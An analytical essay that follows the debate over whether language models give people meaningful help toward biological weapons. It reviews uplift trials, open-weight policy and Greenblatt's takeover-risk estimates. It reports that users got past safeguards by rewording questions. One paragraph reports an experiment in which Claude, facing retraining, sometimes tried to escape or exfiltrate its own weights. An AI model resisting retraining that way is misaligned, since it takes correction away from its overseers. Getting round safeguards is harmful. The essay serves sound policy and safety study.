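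The experts' unrestricted model is the most valuable part of the study for the debate over open weights, since RAND had tested only models with safeguards. It resembles what people could get by downloading a model as capable as GPT-4 and training away its refusals. But 1a3orn had asked the narrower question of whether a jailbroken model would speed up weapons research much more than a safeguarded one plus full access to virology texts. OpenAI could have tested something close to this by giving a third group of experts the standard GPT-4. Without that group, nobody knows how much of the 0.88-point gain experts would also have gotten from a safeguarded model.

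However, the experiment couldn't test the Blocker Principle, which is about whether missing information is the obstacle. As in RAND's study, nobody had to make anything. OpenAI acknowledged this, and its informal observations favour 1a3orn's view. The researchers had been surprised by how much dangerous material was online, including step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips. Because bioterrorism is nevertheless rare, they thought the bottleneck was more likely to be something else, such as access to a laboratory or expertise in microbiology and virology.

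A chatbot can't supply a laboratory, but a_g, the SecureBio co-author, expected models to provide expertise. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a practical test of this, in which people carried out a complex but common procedure with either ChatGPT o1 and the internet or the internet alone. This pilot was also too small to produce statistically significant results.

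In their review of the research on AI and biological risk, Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues ask for a sound theory of how AI could increase the danger and a robust way to test it, requirements similar to 1a3orn's two principles. OpenAI had a reasonable test, although it needed more people. It had much less of a theory of how a better written answer would make an attack more likely.

When criticising Anthropic's unseen data, 1a3orn had also said that science depends on papers "with specific authors that actually describe experiments". OpenAI named thirteen authors, described its methods at length and offered data to download, though it kept the tasks and scoring rubrics secret for safety reasons. The test could also have found either that the model helped or that it did not, as 1a3orn required.

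OpenAI had no clear idea beforehand of which result would count as dangerous. In the comments under the essay, 1a3orn had urged biosecurity organisations to explain what would count as evidence that language models don't add to the risk. OpenAI wanted its test to serve as a "tripwire", but admitted that it didn't know how much extra access to information would be cause for serious concern. It later turned on its stronger biological safeguards for GPT-5, a more capable model, as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Acting without such evidence is much easier to defend when a company restricts its own product, and can loosen the safeguards if they prove unnecessary, than when a law bans the release of open models.

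## What has 1a3orn said since, and has later evidence supported them?

1a3orn doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the results of RAND's or OpenAI's study, or on any later test of whether models help people misuse biology. The LessWrong thread about OpenAI's study has no comment from them. LessWrong users also review each year's posts at the end of the following year, but no review by 1a3orn of their own essay has turned up. People stop writing about a subject for many reasons, so this silence doesn't show whether 1a3orn thinks the later results support the essay.

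1a3orn probably kept writing about other things. A later forum comment that appears to be theirs is about an experiment in which researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that they would retrain it to behave badly, and Claude sometimes tried to escape. The commenter objects to people who left out this setup and just announced that Claude had tried to steal its own weights. The complaint resembles the one in the 2023 essay but isn't about biology.

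Other people did draw conclusions from the early null results. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the review by Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues essentially concluded in December 2024 that current models "do not pose an immediate risk". 1a3orn's main claim was about the evidence rather than the models, and they never said the null results had proved them right.

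Later evidence can test some of what 1a3orn expected. *Propaganda or Science* describes the models of 2023 as providing information much as Google does, "except maybe a little less accurately". In the reply to a_g, 1a3orn expected models to speed up laboratory work only in a generic way, and doubted that a tutor in weapons would add much to what a tutor in biotechnology could offer. In another comment, someone who is probably 1a3orn goes further, arguing that models generalise weakly, so any knowledge of laboratory procedures they can pass on must already be fairly easy to find. Better models released later can count against this general argument, though not against the description of the models of 2023.

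### Answers that experts couldn't look up

In 2025 SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers what to do when laboratory work with viruses goes wrong. The two organisations developed its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that this kind of troubleshooting draws on tacit knowledge, which people pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations rather than from textbooks.

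*AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. It also reports that OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their specialties.

This is strong evidence against treating a language model as a slightly unreliable search engine. If specialists who can search the web get fewer than a quarter of the questions right, a beginner couldn't find the answers with only a little inconvenience. So the test bears directly on the Principle of Substitution, and outsiders can see its design and scores. It also includes the internet comparison that SecureBio's 2023 study lacked.

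But the test compares models with experts, so it doesn't measure uplift, which would require comparing people who have a model with people who don't. Whoever wrote each multiple-choice question has also already noticed what matters about the failed experiment, described it properly and put the right answer among the options. A beginner might not know what to report. AI Frontiers warns that publicly available AI risks "turning amateurs into capable threat actors", which is a much larger claim than the test can support. The test isn't evidence for or against the Blocker Principle either, since nobody had to use the advice.

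### The companies change their assessments

Anthropic ran an uplift trial of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. People with the model did 2.53 times as well on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. Anthropic also turned on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

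The post presents the trial as enough to trigger these protections, but Anthropic's own explanation was more cautious. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk...*, quote the company as calling the step "precautionary and provisional" and saying that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Being unable to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than showing that it exists. Ho and Berg then ask how Anthropic reached its conclusion, as 1a3orn had asked about the company's claims in 2023.

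The trial is relevant to the Principle of Substitution, but the ratio alone doesn't show how well the participants did. A 2.53-fold gain could be a rise from 10% to 25% or from 35% to 89%, which would mean very different things for a would-be attacker. The trial doesn't test the Blocker Principle, because nobody had to acquire a weapon. Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's account of the trial. In the thread under the essay, 1a3orn had told a SecureBio employee that an organisation that wants laws passed on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" and should pay trusted critics to work with it.

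Still, the result supports Anthropic's 2023 forecast that the effect might become serious within two or three years, since about two years later the company could no longer rule out that it had. Anthropic was judging its own forecast, but the forecast was a better guide to those two years than the essay's comparison with Google.

Anthropic's laboratory evidence was much less alarming. AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects claims about AI, quotes the company as saying that it "did not observe any evidence of uplift" in a study of practical work. All the participants had done surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. A model has little room to help people who already succeed without it, so this result may not apply to harder procedures. Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger study.

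OpenAI also changed its assessment, concluding by April 2025 that its models were approaching "high risk", the level at which they could substantially increase the likelihood and frequency of bioterrorist attacks. *How to solve AI biosecurity* calls this a reversal, but OpenAI's 2024 study tested GPT-4 and the new warning concerned much more capable models, so both assessments could be right. The warning is also partly a forecast, since the models were only "approaching" high risk, and on its own it doesn't test either of 1a3orn's principles.

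### Beginners at the computer and in the laboratory

By 2026 researchers had published about twenty papers that measured uplift in biology against a control group. The two most relevant trials here, both from 2026, tested beginners, and their results support different conclusions.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues gave beginners biology problems to solve at a computer. Those without a language model got about 5% right, and those with one got about 17%. The paper's headline figure is a 4.16-fold improvement. The rounded percentages give a ratio of 3.4, so the headline figure presumably comes from an adjusted statistical model. Zhang and colleagues concluded that language models substantially improve novices' performance on tasks previously reserved for trained practitioners.

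*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the paper, points out that 17% is still low, that nobody worked in a real laboratory, and that the only task to test dual-use abilities directly (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) gave the noisiest results. These are good reasons not to treat the study as a measure of how many people could make a weapon. But the Principle of Substitution concerns the difference between the groups, which a low score doesn't cancel. Beginners got a lot from the models that they couldn't get without them. This is also hard to reconcile with the generic speed-up 1a3orn expected, for which they gave 40% as an example.

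The other trial tested practical work. Active Site, a nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, recruited 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that model part of making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers (systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges) turned off. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports as the main result that 5.2% of the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group (p = 0.759).

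This is the most direct test so far of the Blocker Principle. The participants already had a laboratory, which an attacker would have to find, so a lack of premises can't explain why more than 90% of them failed. Several of the best models available in mid-2025 didn't help enough to increase the number who finished. That fits 1a3orn's view that better information may leave the main difficulty in place. It also counts against a_g's prediction that an expert adviser would help beginners overcome practical obstacles, at least for those models.

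However, the percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have cut a beginner's chances to a fifth or nearly tripled them. Even a 40% improvement, the size of 1a3orn's example, would have raised the success rate only from 6.6% to about 9%, and a trial this small would almost certainly not detect that. The success rate also counts only people who completed the whole sequence, and a model could help people through several steps without getting them through the last one. It might also help someone with a year of training more than someone with none.

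Outsiders can judge this trial better than most company tests, because Active Site published it and other researchers asked people to predict the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with excellent prediction records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift...*. They also asked how the results changed the respondents' views on biological risk. Predictions are a good way to settle what would count as evidence, as 1a3orn had urged.

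### Would a tutor without safeguards add much?

1a3orn had argued that people can get nearly all the same help from a safeguarded model by rewording their questions to sound innocent. In a reply to a_g in the same thread, 1a3orn estimated that people could ask more than 80% of the relevant laboratory questions innocently. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this, as 89.6% of participants in their study reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. In 2023, however, RAND's teams had found the safeguards on one of the models they used much harder to get around.

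This supports 1a3orn's argument against singling out open models. But if models help beginners and the safeguards don't stop them, the companies' own chatbots are part of the danger. The extra risk from open weights also depends on how well companies guard their closed models. Protections like ASL-3 should widen the gap in risk between open and closed models if they work, which would weaken 1a3orn's argument. Active Site's trial couldn't measure this gap, because everyone who had a model had one with the classifiers off.

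1a3orn also expected specialised biology models to be far more useful for biotechnology research than language models. The two kinds of model were fairly separate at the time. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says the specialised tools are awkward for outsiders, who may have to download code, work out what to enter and interpret the results. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which published the policy paper that 1a3orn criticised, has also published *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. It cites evidence that language models acting as agents, which write code and carry out long tasks, can now operate these tools for their users. So even if 1a3orn was right that specialised models are more useful for the biology itself, language models may make them usable.

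### Accepting the danger without campaigning against open weights

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, rejects much of 1a3orn's scepticism but still opposes a campaign against open models. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), written after Anthropic released Opus 4, he estimates that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-safeguarded closed models had this ability.

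Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt takes covid to have killed about 30 million people, and thinks such models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An increase of exactly 0.1% gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33%, or some deaths from pandemics worse than covid. He values the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large.

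Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that releasing the models would probably do more good than harm, because he worries more about later AI systems taking control from humans. Open weights let researchers outside the companies examine and modify a model, which helps them work on preventing a takeover. Open releases also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. On these figures, a year of open models would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the expected toll by one part in 16,000.

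Because the stakes are so lopsided, a tiny effect on takeover risk decides the question, and nobody can measure an effect that small or even be sure whether it raises or lowers the risk. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models could also increase the risk by helping more people advance AI. One commenter said that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, the world could get most of the research benefit without releasing the most dangerous models. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain.

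He won't campaign for releasing such models, because he sees release as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. But he thinks people who are mainly worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against it either, partly because a fight with the supporters of open models would be politically damaging. He thinks they should instead press companies to test their models properly and keep their safety promises. He expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help, and probably also once they can help invent new bioweapons.

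1a3orn had asked for harms to be weighed against benefits in this way, though they had medicine in mind rather than takeover. They would have more reason to object to the 0.1%, which is a judgement rather than an experimental result. Greenblatt says it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are. A commenter argued that hardly anyone tries to kill as many people as possible, since terrorists leave plenty of easier methods unused. Greenblatt replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough for probabilities this low. He also thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, used well, could already give amateurs substantial help. Active Site's later results are a reason to lower that figure, but only slightly, because so few participants in either group finished.

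Greenblatt and 1a3orn agree more about prevention than about the danger. Greenblatt thinks much better screening of orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk from models at this level, though not from models that can help with advanced weapons research. 1a3orn made the same kind of argument in the comparison with uranium and the atomic bomb.
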